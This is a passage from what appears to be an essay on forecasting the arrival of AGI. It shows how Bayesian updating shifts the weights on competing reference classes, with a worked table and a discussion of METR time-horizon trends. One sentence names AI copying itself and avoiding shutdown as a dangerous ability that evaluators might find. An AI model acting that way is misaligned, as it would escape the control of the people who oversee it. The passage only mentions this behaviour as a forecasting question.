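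| Class's forecast for AGI | Old weight | Probability it gave the proof | Product | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.4 | 2% | 0.008 | 7% |
| 15% | 0.3 | 6% | 0.018 | 16% |
| 70% | 0.3 | 30% | 0.090 | 78% |

The average chance of AGI jumps from 27.5% to 57%. That is a large change from one event, and it depends on the invented figures. If the proof had a probability of 12% under the third class, the average would rise only to 46%. A count of failed years also doesn't imply a probability for a mathematical proof, so the forecaster has to choose one. It is easy to choose dishonestly once the outcome is known, which is a good reason to write the probabilities down in advance. This also ends a game of reference class tennis, because players can no longer claim afterwards that whatever happened was likely under their class.

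The same rule lowers the weight of the fast class if the date passes without AGI. That outcome had probabilities of 95%, 85% and 30% under the three classes, so their original weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become about 0.52, 0.35 and 0.12.

Evidence changes the weights forecasters give to reference classes only when those classes make different predictions about the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring their two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

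The next few years should help forecasters choose between reference classes for the date of AGI, because some of the classes lead to different forecasts for that period. Extending METR's curve puts a month-long time horizon between April 2028 and September 2029, while a forecaster who expects AI to stall as fusion did should give that a low probability. By the end of 2029, forecasters should be giving one of those two classes much less weight.
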